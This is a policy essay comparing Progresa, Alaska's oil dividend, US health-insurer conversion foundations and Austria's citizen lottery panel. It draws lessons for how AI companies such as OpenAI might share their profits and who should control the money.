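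In the supplement to their study, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2018) describe a precinct in the state of San Luis Potosí that contained six settlements with 97 inhabitants in total. The name matching had wrongly placed Ciudad Valles, a city of more than 100,000, in that precinct. Using map coordinates, they found that the recorded population was wrong in 71% of De La O's precincts.

Such errors distort the results because De La O measured turnout by dividing votes by the adult population. Suppose 600 people vote in a precinct with 1,000 adults. If the matching leaves out a village with 400 adults, turnout appears to be 100% instead of 60%. Several precincts with extreme values happened to be in the early group, which made the programme look more effective than it was.

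The same precincts had extreme values in 1994, three years before Progresa existed. When Imai and colleagues adjusted De La O's original data for how each precinct had voted in 1994, the estimated effect on turnout fell from 5.3 points to about 0.3, and the estimated effect on the PRI's vote fell from 3.7 to 0.9. They then replaced the flawed population figures with official counts of registered voters. The table gives the main estimates in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

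| Data used | Effect on turnout | Effect on the PRI's vote |
|---|---|---|
| De La O's precincts, as a share of adults | +5.3 (−0.6 to 11.3) | +3.7 (0.5 to 6.8) |
| De La O's precincts, as a share of registered voters | −0.7 (−2.5 to 1.1) | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.3) |
| Corrected precincts, as a share of registered voters | −0.5 (−2.3 to 1.2) | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.0) |

De La O counted all adults because Progresa itself might have increased the number of registered voters. Women needed identification to enrol, and the usual document was a voter card. In most of Imai and colleagues' tests, the early villages did not register more people.

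The reanalysis is more convincing because it uses the villages' actual locations, and because the original result disappears even without the new map. The payments may still have had some effect. The confidence interval allows for a gain of up to 2 points for the PRI, which could decide a close election. The experiment also compares people who had been eligible for 21 months with people eligible for six, so it would not detect any gratitude that both groups felt by election day.

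A second experiment partly fills that gap. Imai and colleagues designed a large randomised trial of Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance programme, in which only some areas got early help with enrolment. In the 2006 election, the PAN, by then in power, had a vote share 0.9 points lower in those areas than in the others, a difference well within the range of chance. But the trial compared only 129 groups of precincts, so it could not rule out a gain of about 3 points.

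Other evidence is mixed. *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, by Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, found that Progresa and its successors had no electoral effect in 2000 or 2012 and a negative one in 2006. Using exit polls, however, Díaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni found that people enrolled in the programme were 17% more likely to vote for the governing party in 2000 and 11% more likely in 2006. But recipients differ from other voters in ways that polls measure badly, and they may tell a pollster what they think the government wants to hear. De La O also cites a cash programme in Uruguay that seems to have increased support for the government even after the payments ended.

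Progresa's payments probably won the Mexican government few votes, if any. Imai and colleagues point out that voters have little reason to thank one party for a programme that all the major parties supported and that the government could not withhold. An AI firm that paid people by formula might get more gratitude than a Mexican president did, because nobody else would have voted for the payment.

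### Alaska's first plan and Zobel v. Williams

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals in a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it. In 1980 the legislature decided to share some of the earnings with residents, and its first plan paid each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. In the first year, a resident since statehood would have received $1,050 and a resident of one year $50.

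Alaska's original formula was published and left officials no choice, but it favoured longer-term residents over newer ones. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, lawyers who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck the plan down by eight votes to one because it denied newer residents the equal protection of the law.

Alaska had argued that the plan would encourage people to stay, give residents an interest in managing the fund prudently, and reward past contributions to the state. The court replied that paying people for years they had already spent in Alaska did nothing for the first two aims, which a payment for future residence would have served equally well. It rejected the third aim altogether because a state that could reward past contributions with cash might go on to ration other benefits and services by length of residence.

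The legislature had already passed a fallback, and in 1982 Alaska paid $1,000 to every resident who had lived there for at least six months, including children. Each year's dividend has been the same for every recipient since then, although the state now requires a full calendar year of residence and excludes some people with criminal convictions.

The equal protection clause binds governments, so the reasoning in *Zobel* would not stop an AI firm from setting up a private fund that paid its longest-standing users more than its newest ones. Other laws forbid some kinds of discrimination, such as by race, but a firm could still write many rules that favoured people it wanted to please.

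### The original dividend formula

From 1983 Alaska calculated the dividend from the fund's income over the previous five years:

money for dividends = 0.5 × 0.21 × total net income over five years

The state then subtracted some costs and divided the rest by the number of eligible people. Suppose the fund earned $3 billion a year for five years, or $15 billion in all. The formula would set aside $1.575 billion, which would give 630,000 people $2,500 each. Because the formula used five years of income, a single bad year on the stock market had less effect on the payment. A year with no income would reduce it by only a fifth.

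The formula counted profits only once the fund had sold an investment, so a rise in the price of shares it kept did not increase the dividend. The managers could therefore move income from one year to another by choosing when to sell. This gave them some influence over the dividend despite the formula, even if they had no political motive for the timing of sales.

Alaska's legislature followed the formula for more than three decades, though it could have changed the law at any time. The payment ranged from about $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015. Oil revenue paid for most of the state's public services in those years, and Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so politicians rarely had to choose between paying the dividend and funding services such as schools.

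### The 2016 veto and what followed

That changed when oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left the state with a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of the roughly twice as much set by the formula.

Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former senators. They argued that the law already required the fund to transfer the full amount, so the governor had nothing to veto. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), Alaska's Supreme Court disagreed. The state's constitution generally forbids setting aside revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment did not exempt the dividend from this ban. The legislature must therefore appropriate money for the dividend every year, and the governor can veto some or all of it.

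The ruling left the formula in law but made it non-binding. In 2018 the legislature passed another law that lets it withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year. The law doesn't specify how to divide that money between dividends and public services, so legislators argue about it every spring.

| Year | Dividend per person | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The formula |
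| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto |
| 2018 | $1,600 | The legislature |
| 2020 | $992 | The legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284 | The legislature, including $662 for energy costs |
| 2023 | $1,312 | The legislature |
| 2024 | $1,702 | The legislature, including about $300 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The legislature |

Under the old formula, the 2025 dividend would have been more than $3,000.

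These figures support the view that a rule can fix who gets paid while politicians keep control of the amount. Nobody in Alaska can cut the dividend for one district or one union, so the kind of favouritism that Molinar Horcasitas and Weldon found in Pronasol is impossible. But a politician can promise everyone more. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a full dividend and repayment of what residents had lost since 2016. In September 2022, weeks before Dunleavy won a second term, the state paid the largest dividend in its history. High oil prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given the state more money to spend, so the election may not have been the reason, though it gave legislators no reason to pay less.

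An equal cut also takes a larger share of income from the poor. When the dividend drops by $1,000, a family of four loses $4,000 whatever it earns. That is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income. An income tax that raised the same amount would have taken much more from the richer family.

There is a reasonable case for Walker's veto. The state was running out of savings, and a fixed dividend would have meant new taxes or deeper cuts to schools and health care. The formula was written for a period of high oil revenue and made no provision for such a shortfall, and someone had to be able to change it. Alaskans who disliked the veto could at least vote against anyone who supported it.

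Still, politicians followed the formula only while it was easy to do so. A promise to pay out AI profits by formula might likewise be kept in full in good years but lead to a fight over the money in the first bad one. AI could make that problem worse, because tax revenue from wages might fall just as more people came to depend on the dividend.

### Plans to share AI gains by formula

Several people and organisations now want something like Alaska's dividend for AI. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that shares its name with one of the sketches in the 2020 Windfall Clause report, has the widest reach. Anna Yelizarova presented its plan in Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. The trust would manage money that AI companies gave under a windfall clause. Its assets would belong to all of humanity, and it would use them to pay a basic income.

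The trust would pay the poorest people first and raise the minimum income over time. The $488 billion a year in the Windfall Clause example came to only $49 each when everyone shared it. If the trust paid only the roughly 800 million people living in extreme poverty, each would get about $610 a year, which would nearly double the income of someone living on $2 a day.

Paying the poorest first would do far more good than paying everyone a little, but it requires identifying who is poor. Progresa needed a census, a household survey and a government willing to run both. A global trust would have to identify the poor in countries with no recent census, and in some where officials want to choose the recipients themselves. Paying every adult in the poorest districts, without testing each household, would be cheaper and harder to manipulate, though some of the money would go to people who were not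 poor.

The Windfall Trust is still working out its governance, its legal form and how it would distribute money, so it isn't yet clear who would decide the size of the payments. The companies' contributions would limit what the trust could pay. Within that limit, somebody would have to choose how much to pay now and how much to invest, as Alaska's legislators do.

OpenAI proposed a national version in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper it published in April 2026. A public wealth fund would give every American citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI produces. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify how much the fund would hold or pay. It suggested that policymakers and AI companies work out together how to finance it, which would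 give the companies a say in the amount.

Sam Altman had proposed a more specific plan in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value. A fund would distribute the proceeds equally to all adult citizens. Altman estimated that each could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, and suggested a constitutional amendment to limit how much politicians could change the tax rate. The amendment would have protected the fund's income from yearly bargaining like Alaska's since 2017. OpenAI's 2026 proposal includes neither a tax rate nor a constitutional limit.

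In an October 2025 paper on policies for AI's economic effects, Anthropic also listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the options for a future in which AI disrupts the economy very quickly. President Donald Trump had ordered officials that February to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, but the order did not promise payments to the public, and a fund can own shares for the public's benefit without making any.

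| Plan | Who would be paid | Who would set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Trust | All of humanity, starting with the poorest | Not yet settled, but limited by what companies give |
| Altman's 2021 plan | Adult American citizens, equally | Congress, possibly within constitutional limits on the tax rate |
| OpenAI's 2026 proposal | American citizens | Not specified, with companies helping to decide how to finance the fund |

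The amounts could be modest at first. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each of about 340 million Americans $118 a year. If the fund grew twentyfold, Congress could cut a family of four's payments by more than $4,700 a year by halving the payout rate, and the rate would probably become a leading issue in every election.

A company could put the amount beyond the reach of its own directors and yearly politics more easily than Alaska could. It could transfer a fixed number of shares to an independent trust whose founding document set the payout rate, and give recipients the right to sue if the trustees paid less. Alaska's constitution prevented its legislature from making such a commitment by ordinary law, but it doesn't apply to a private trust. The drawback would be the inflexibility that Walker faced in 2016.

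## Health insurers that became companies: California and New York

An AI company can choose to put its pledged shares in an independent trust. In the 1990s, California required something similar of two nonprofit health plans. To become for-profit companies, they had to endow charities with what they were worth. When a large New York insurer became a for-profit company a few years later, politicians took most of the money and divided it themselves.

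A nonprofit has no owners, and in California the assets it builds up from tax breaks and customers' payments must stay in charitable use. So if it becomes a company with shareholders, someone has to value it and give that amount to another charity, usually called a conversion foundation. Grantmakers In Health, an association of funders, counted more than 134 new conversion foundations in fifteen years, with over $15 billion in assets.

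### Health Net's managers name a price

Health Net was California's second-largest health maintenance organisation, an insurer that provides care through its own network of doctors. In 1991 its managers planned to convert it into a for-profit company and buy it for $108 million. The 32 managers would pay only $1.5 million themselves, and Health Net would pay the rest over 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. State law required Health Net to give its fair market value to a charity, so a lower price would let the managers keep more of the public's money.

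Outsiders soon offered more, but Health Net rejected $135 million from an insurance company and $200 million from an investor group. By November it valued itself at $127 million, while outside offers had reached $300 million, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Critics accused the board of self-dealing because buyout team members dominated it.

The conversion went through in 1992 and created the California Wellness Foundation with about $350 million, more than three times the managers' first figure. The foundation's *Our Story* gives activists some of the credit. The rival bids must have helped too, since they gave regulators a price the managers had not chosen.

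### Blue Cross of California: from $100 million to $3 billion

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Blue Cross raised $517 million by selling some of WellPoint's shares to the public, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. Blue Cross itself was still a nonprofit, so on paper it had not converted. Regulators approved the deal without requiring it to set anything aside for charity, which they later decided was a mistake.

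Blue Cross of California first offered $100 million. Gary Mendoza, the state's Commissioner of Corporations, rejected the offer because it was far below the value the company had built up as a nonprofit, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. By early 1996 regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its entire 80% stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a survey of such deals by the consumer group Community Catalyst, puts the final value at more than $3.2 billion.

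The money went to two new charities. The California Endowment started with $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation with $2.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Between them they received cash and WellPoint shares. The HealthCare Foundation held the shares, sold them in stages over the following years and passed most of the proceeds to the Endowment.

The Endowment is a private foundation, so the 20% limit on voting stock applied to it. The HealthCare Foundation began as a social welfare organisation, a kind of nonprofit that the limit doesn't cover, so it could take its time selling its WellPoint stock. Selling most of WellPoint quickly would probably have driven down the price.

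California also took steps to keep the insurer from running the charities. Mendoza's department hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on the foundations' mission and governance. Executive search firms helped find the Endowment's first directors.

The attorney general required the Endowment to spend at least another $150 million over the three years after its first 147 grants, which were worth $32 million. That is $50 million a year, or about 5.6% of the $900 million it started with. Even so, the *Business Journal* described the heads of both foundations as guarding their money like misers.

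### Empire Blue Cross and the health workers' raises

Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield, New York's largest nonprofit health insurer, lost about $800 million and half its subscribers between 1986 and 1995. Its directors decided it could survive only as a for-profit company and planned to put its full value into a new health foundation, much as California had required. The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, approved the valuation and the foundation plans in 2000 but thought the conversion needed a change in the law.

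The health workers' union 1199/SEIU and an association of hospitals blocked that change. In August 2001 Empire's directors wrote to Governor George Pataki and the leaders of the legislature that $1 billion was available for a health foundation. They said the only serious obstacle they could see was disagreement over how to divide the foundation's income, which only the politicians could resolve.

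Pataki proposed a bill in January 2002, and the legislature passed it within a day. The bill gave 95% of Empire's value to a state fund and 5% to a new foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$1 Billion Conversion Plan Draws Criticism in N.Y* put the foundation's share at about $50 million.

The largest part of the state's money, more than $700 million over three years, was for recruiting and keeping health workers, mainly through higher pay. Members of 1199/SEIU would get raises of about 13%. The rest would fund prescription drugs for low-income older people, treatment for breast and cervical cancer, Medicaid for disabled people and other health programmes. Community Catalyst claims the whole 95% went to raises, but judges who disagreed with each other in a later lawsuit both put the workers' share at about two-thirds of the total.

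Pataki, a Republican, was running for re-election that year. Community Catalyst accuses him of using the money to buy the support of the union's president, Dennis Rivera. The union endorsed him, and he won a third term in November. Opponents alleged that his office and the union had settled the terms in secret talks, though nobody proved this in court. Legislators also gained, because the money helped them balance the state's health budget, as *Taking a Lesson From New York’s Billion-Dollar Blue Cross Heist* (2002), an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, complained.

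This looks more like patronage than any of OpenAI's published grants do. A politician directed hundreds of millions of dollars to a well-organised group that had been opposing him, and the group then backed him. The workers may well have deserved the raises, and hospitals needed staff. Supporters of the law also argued that New York already had many programmes for the poor and didn't need a foundation to help them, according to the magazine Managed Care. But one-off money is an odd way to pay for salaries, since workers expect to keep a raise after the money runs out.

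### Consumers Union v. State

Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, sued in August 2002 along with several Empire subscribers and patients' groups. They wanted all the money to go to a health foundation. Empire's first share sale raised $417.5 million that November, and a trial judge ordered the state to keep the proceeds in a separate account while the case continued.

New York's highest court dismissed every claim in *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State* in June 2005. But Judge Read, writing for the majority, accepted that the subscribers could sue to protect Empire's assets, because otherwise nobody would. The attorney general would normally have brought such a case, but he had to defend the legislature's law, and the same law protected Empire's directors from being sued.

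Judge Read then rejected their arguments. The subscribers had bought insurance from Empire and owned none of its assets. New York had not taken Empire's property, because Empire chose to convert knowing how the law required the money to be used. Empire had also helped finance hospitals since 1934, so in her view paying hospital staff fell within its historic mission.

Two judges dissented in part. Judge G.B. Smith thought the directors might have breached their duties by asking politicians to decide how to use the assets, and he saw no good reason for the legislature to excuse them. Judge R.S. Smith warned that a legislature could use the same reasoning to make an art museum spend 95% of its money on prisons. The majority dismissed this example as far removed from the facts of the case. Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) shared the dissenters' concern, arguing in *The Common Law Power of the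 Legislature* that centuries of common law denied legislatures the power to redirect charitable funds.

The ruling might not let a state take an AI charity's money. Read stressed that Empire had never been a 501(c)(3) charity, which the OpenAI Foundation is. She also distinguished Empire's case from one in Illinois, where the legislature ordered an energy foundation to hand over $125 million of the $225 million it had received from a power company. A federal court held this to be an unconstitutional taking because the foundation already owned the money. Politicians therefore have a better chance of redirecting a windfall before it reaches an independent foundation than afterwards.

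### Independence, speed and public say

| | California's Blue Cross | New York's Empire |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the value | Two new foundations | The state (95%) and a new foundation (5%) |
| Who chose how to spend it | Directors independent of the insurer | The governor and legislature, for the state's part |
| Planned pace | Gradual, from a lasting endowment | Most of it within three years |
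| Public say | State officials set the terms, but nobody elects the directors | Elected politicians decided, with almost no public debate |

Both states took away the insurer's choice over where the money went. New York gave that choice to politicians, and the law also gave them influence over the smaller foundation by letting them nominate its directors.

New York planned to spend the money much faster. A $1 billion foundation that paid out 5% a year would need 14 years to spend the $700 million the state set aside for health workers. A slow endowment might be of little use to people who had just lost their jobs to AI, but it would still have money for people who lost theirs ten years later.

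New York's public hearings in the 1990s had discussed a different plan from the one legislators approved at around midnight. Chuck Bell of Consumers Union told City Limits that it felt like a "bait-and-switch". New York ought to have given the public more say, since voters could punish Pataki and the legislators. Six months of legislative debate might have produced a fairer result, or the same result with more lobbying.

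### Boards that choose their own successors

A weakness of California's solution is that once a private foundation has its first directors, they usually choose their successors. They don't answer to voters or shareholders, and the attorney general can sue them for stealing money but not for having poor priorities. Rob Reich's complaint that nobody can vote out a big donor also applies to these directors, even though they didn't earn the money they give away.

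Their mandates also give them wide discretion. Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations* noted that foundations endowed by health plans were giving away $450 million a year and interpreting "health" very broadly. The California Wellness Foundation treated gun violence as a public health problem from its earliest years. Few insurers would have picked such a divisive cause, so the choice is good evidence that the foundation was independent of Health Net, but Californians who disagreed with it could do nothing about it.

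Colorado and New Mexico tried to give the public more influence. At the Caring for Colorado Foundation, a community committee nominates three people for each vacancy on the board, and the governor picks one. The rule was a compromise, reached after Governor Bill Owens sought the power to appoint directors without consulting the community. It stops the governor from simply appointing a friend, but the board still has some influence over who joins it because it appoints the committee.

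New Mexico's Con Alma Health Foundation reserved three seats on its board for people who represent the uninsured and underserved, and three for the Navajo, Apache and Pueblo peoples. Community Catalyst admired the design but objected when the state's insurance superintendent, who had overseen the conversion, put himself on the first board and became its president. It feared people would suspect him of voting on grants for political reasons.

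### The terms OpenAI's critics want

In September 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen wrote in its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta* that Blue Cross of California was perhaps the key precedent for OpenAI. More than 50 organisations made the same comparison in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They asked Bonta to determine the full value of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets and transfer them to one or more separate charities with independent boards.

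The California Endowment signed the petition. Richard Tate, head of the California Wellness Foundation, said his foundation existed because earlier attorneys general had intervened, according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). These groups know the precedent well but aren't neutral, because some of the nonprofits that signed could expect grants from a new charity.

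Public Citizen argued in *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* that OpenAI's nonprofit could not negotiate a fair price with the company because Sam Altman would be on both sides. Health Net's board had the same conflict of interest in 1991. Public Citizen also thought the nonprofit should not hold a large stake in the company.

Bonta's 2025 agreement did not require a separate board for the OpenAI Foundation's grants. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the result had "a bazillion conflicts of interest". According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 for an independent valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and for a review of whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance is independent enough.

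One argument against the California terms is that selling shares early can forfeit growth, as Bret Taylor and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) both suggested. Earlier conversions show that this growth can be large. The California Wellness Foundation's $350 million grew to more than $1 billion after Health Net went through several mergers. Empire's directors valued the company at $1 billion in 2001, and the stock market valued it at about $2 billion the next year. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that by June 2005 the conversion was expected to bring the state up to $4 billion. The first sale had covered only a fifth of the shares, so most were still unsold when their value rose.

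These are all successes, though, and the argument is about when to sell, not who should decide. An independent board could keep OpenAI shares if it expected them to do well, or sell them gradually, as the California HealthCare Foundation did with its WellPoint shares.

A better objection is that full separation would end the charity's control of the company. California's conversion foundations did not need to supervise an insurer. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can stop it from releasing a dangerous model, a power that even the critics at Not For Private Gain value. If the Foundation handed everything over to an outside charity, nobody would hold that power for the public.

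The petitioners doubted that this control worked in practice. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but investors and employees objected. He soon returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI responded that nearly all its employees had supported him and that the board had since become stronger.

The Foundation could also transfer its 26% stake to an independent charity and keep its Class N shares and the safety committee. This would weaken its control over the company's board only a little, but the Foundation would need a modest endowment to pay for its oversight work. The new charity could fund a critic of OpenAI without asking directors who also run the company.

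If the new charity were a private foundation, the 5% payout rule would apply, and it would have to sell nearly a quarter of its OpenAI shares, usually within five years, to get below the 20% limit. Somebody would still have to appoint its board, and the fight over those appointments could be much harder than the one in Colorado, where a governor and consumer groups quarreled over board seats at a foundation about a thousandth of the size.

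## Austria's Good Council and OpenAI's advisory commission

Whoever appoints the board of a conversion foundation gains some influence over the money. Choosing the decision-makers by lottery avoids this. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 people, picked by lot, give away €25 million of her inheritance. A year later OpenAI asked a small group of prominent Americans how its nonprofit should use its money, but left the decisions to its own board.

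### Choosing 50 people by lot

Engelhorn descends from the founder of the chemical company BASF and inherited millions when her grandmother died in 2022, according to Courthouse News. Austria has no inheritance tax. Engelhorn campaigns for one and objected that birth alone had put her in a position of power, according to TimesLIVE's *Austrian heiress gives wealth to social, climate and left-wing groups* (2024). She called the panel the Guter Rat, or Good Council.

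The polling firm that ran the lottery described it in *Auswahl der Mitglieder des Guten Rats* (Haselmayer, 2024). After agreeing that the project served a public interest, Austria's interior ministry supplied 10,000 random addresses from the national register of residents. Anyone aged 16 or over whose main home was in Austria could get an invitation. The organisers expected about 5% of those invited to sign up, but 14% did (1,424 people).

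These volunteers were not typical Austrians. University graduates were about six times as likely to sign up as people with only compulsory schooling, and people who thought wealth was unfairly distributed were twice as likely to do so as people who thought it was fairly distributed. So the firm held a second lottery, in which a computer picked 50 members and 15 substitutes who together resembled the population on nine characteristics, including age, income, schooling, region and opinion on the distribution of wealth. The council's make-up differed from Austria's by only 1.5 percentage points on average. But this lottery could not correct for traits that nobody measured, such as willingness to spend six weekends discussing money.

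Members received €1,200 a weekend, twelve times what Austria's citizens' council on climate had paid. The organisers also covered travel, hotels, meals, childcare and interpreters, and several members at first suspected a scam.

### Six weekends in Salzburg

Engelhorn put the €25 million in an escrow account before the council first met, in March 2024. She ruled out unconstitutional or inhumane groups, profit-making organisations and political parties, though one member had come hoping to help found a new party. Otherwise the council could support whomever it liked, but if it failed to reach a widely supported decision, the money would go back to her.

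The first two weekends consisted mostly of lectures. To show how unequal Austrian wealth is, the organisers gave one group of members a centimetre of toilet paper and filled three large travel bags with rolls for the billionaires. Members then split into smaller groups by subject, looked for organisations to support and argued about them with the help of moderators. In one group, two members insisted on a project that the rest distrusted. The moderator had everyone say how they felt before discussing the facts, and the group settled on a much smaller grant.

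In June the council announced its 77 recipients, which work on issues such as nature conservation, education, health, poverty and affordable housing. The grants ranged from €40,000 to €1.6 million, averaged about €325,000 and were to be paid over a couple of years. Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024) counts 80 projects, so some organisations may have received money for more than one.

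### The power Engelhorn kept

Engelhorn said she had no influence on the outcome, according to The Swiss Times' *Experiment* (2024). She could not veto a recipient or take the money back if she disliked the list. But she had chosen the sum, the exclusions, the organisers and the subject, which was the distribution of wealth. Her organisers arranged the lectures.

The choice of subject may have affected the result. Haselmayer and Schindler (2024) found in *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* that when members registered, about three-quarters of those tracked thought Austria's wealth was unfairly distributed, close to the national figure. By the end 97% thought so, and the share who called it "very unfair" had risen from 39% to 75%. The recipients included several prominent left-wing groups.

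The lectures can't explain most of the change, because more than 90% of members already thought the distribution unfair just before the first weekend. Haselmayer and Schindler suggest that media coverage of the project may have changed members' minds, or that they gave the answers they thought the council wanted. Either way, the people who spent the money no longer resembled the public on the question that mattered most to the donor.

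An AI firm could influence a panel in the same way without interfering in its votes. If the firm asked the panel how AI could help local communities, and had its own staff pick the speakers, the panel would probably fund many AI projects. The firm could avoid this by letting an independent body write the question and hire the organisers.

Engelhorn kept much less power than most donors do. She could not reward a helpful charity or punish a critic, and applicants had no reason to flatter her.

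### What the members thought of it

Of the 39 members who answered the final survey, 37 called the council a good or very good thing, and about nine in ten approved of the overall results. The 11 who didn't answer may have been less happy, but even if all of them disliked the council, the 37 who liked it were 74% of the full membership. The Good Council commissioned this research itself, which is a reason for some caution.

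The complaints are more useful to anyone planning another panel. About a fifth of those surveyed thought some members had too much influence, and about 40% would have preferred other experts, at least in part. One member said the mood worsened as decisions about money approached, and people began offering to support each other's projects. Another described a group in which one forceful man proposed recipients that suited him, and his colleagues, who were tired, approved them with little discussion. But a third, from the same group, remembered thorough research and no dominant personalities.

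Haselmayer and Schindler also found that the share of members active in a club, party or civic group rose from 8% to 32%, and that dissatisfaction with Austrian democracy grew. They had no control group, so they could not tell how much of either change the council had caused. A study comparing members with non-members was still in preparation. Members' approval does not show how much good the 77 grants did, and measuring that would require a study of the recipients.

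### OpenAI's commission

OpenAI appointed its commission in April 2025, when the company still planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The Decoder lists the members as the labour and civil rights activist Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the political and financial adviser Jack Oliver, and Robert Ross of The California Endowment. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, ran the commission, which had 90 days to complete its work.

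Goldman (2025), writing in *Fortune*, was suspicious of the timing because OpenAI promised to use the advice well before the end of 2025, when it hoped to have finished restructuring. But the members did not simply defer to OpenAI. In July they concluded that AI was "too consequential" for the private sector to govern alone and that the nonprofit should be independent of the business.

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) reported hearing from more than 500 people and 100 organisations through meetings, written requests for ideas and community-led sessions. By its count, these organisations represented over 7 million Americans. It arranged every meeting itself and questioned OpenAI's senior researchers. Two of the groups it quoted, PICO California and the San Francisco Foundation, belonged to the coalition campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring.

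The commission heard from the public mainly through organisations, which may want grants themselves. A lottery avoids this problem. The commission recommended emergency money for community groups and long partnerships with "trusted intermediaries", a description that fits many of the organisations it consulted. That may have been good advice at a time when other funders were withdrawing. But the commission was much less likely to hear from a laid-off clerk who belonged to no union, church or charity. In Austria, that clerk would have had the same chance of an invitation as anyone else.

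For transparency, the commission wanted clear selection criteria, public dashboards showing where grants went, and a yearly report that admitted mistakes. It wanted communities to help set priorities through regional hubs, and ordinary people on the nonprofit's staff. It also wanted term limits for grantmaking staff so that nobody controlled the money for too long.

Its advice on separating the nonprofit from the business was less specific. It asked for directors loyal first to the mission, strict conflict-of-interest rules and protection from interference by the company. It did not ask OpenAI to keep the nonprofit's directors off the company's board, which would have been the simplest way to separate the two.

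### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI thanked the commission and described its findings as independent. The findings were not binding, as Newsday reported. The commission then disbanded, so it could not press OpenAI to act on them.

| What the commission recommended | What OpenAI or its Foundation has done |
|---|---|
| Keep the business under nonprofit control | Kept it, as OpenAI had already decided in May 2025 |
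| Protect the nonprofit from the company's interference | Adopted conflict rules, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board |
| Guarantee the nonprofit enough money | Gave it about 26% of the company, with no minimum payout |
| Set up a fast emergency fund, designed with communities | Promised $50 million within days and made the first grants in December, with the board choosing the winners |
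| Fund trusted groups for the long term | Made mostly one-off grants to community groups |
| Pay for independent safety research | Made more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, some of them for safety |
| Publish dashboards and yearly accounts of the grants | Published winners' names, but apparently no dashboard |
| Give communities a lasting role in decisions | Used outside advisers in the first open call, but apparently set up no permanent body |

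OpenAI has mostly followed the commission's advice about what to fund. It has done much less about who decides, and may even have gone backwards, since its second open call named no outside reviewers. Where OpenAI's actions do match the recommendations, the commission may not have caused them; the pressure over nonprofit control, for example, had come from the attorneys general.

The commission had also wanted an independent report card on OpenAI and its peers a year later. A report card on OpenAI appeared in October 2026, but critics of the restructuring almost certainly wrote it.

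The main difference between the two cases is that Engelhorn gave up the money before she knew what the council would do with it. If OpenAI had put the first $50 million in escrow and let the commission choose the recipients, OpenAI would have lost its discretion over that sum, even though it had picked the commission's members.

### Whether a panel could allocate billions

The cost of a panel would not be a serious obstacle. The Good Council's members earned:

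50 members × 6 weekends × €1,200 = €360,000

That is 1.4 cents for each euro they gave away. Hotels, moderators, interpreters and a film crew added to the cost, but even if the full bill were ten times as high, it would be about 14 cents per euro. The cost depends on how many people meet and for how long, so the same panel would cost far less per euro if it distributed €1 billion.

Finding the time to choose well would be harder. The Good Council had twelve days to learn about the subject and pick 77 recipients. This table shows what would happen if similar panels handled larger sums, with one euro counted as one dollar. The last row covers a hypothetical 5% payout from the OpenAI Foundation.

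| Money to give away | Average grant if one panel picks 77 recipients | Panels needed to keep grants at the Austrian average |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $325,000 | 1 |
| $1 billion | $13 million | 40 |
| $8.35 billion | $108 million | 334 |

Few charities could spend $108 million sensibly. But 334 panels would need 16,700 members a year, and many of the panels would consider the same applicants.

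A single panel could instead divide the money between causes, such as medical research and support for laid-off workers, and leave individual grants to professional staff. Fifty ordinary people are well placed to say whether children or pensioners should come first, but few of them could judge the design of a vaccine trial. The staff would have a lot of discretion, so the panel, not the firm, would need the power to dismiss them.

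#### Lobbying and repeat rounds

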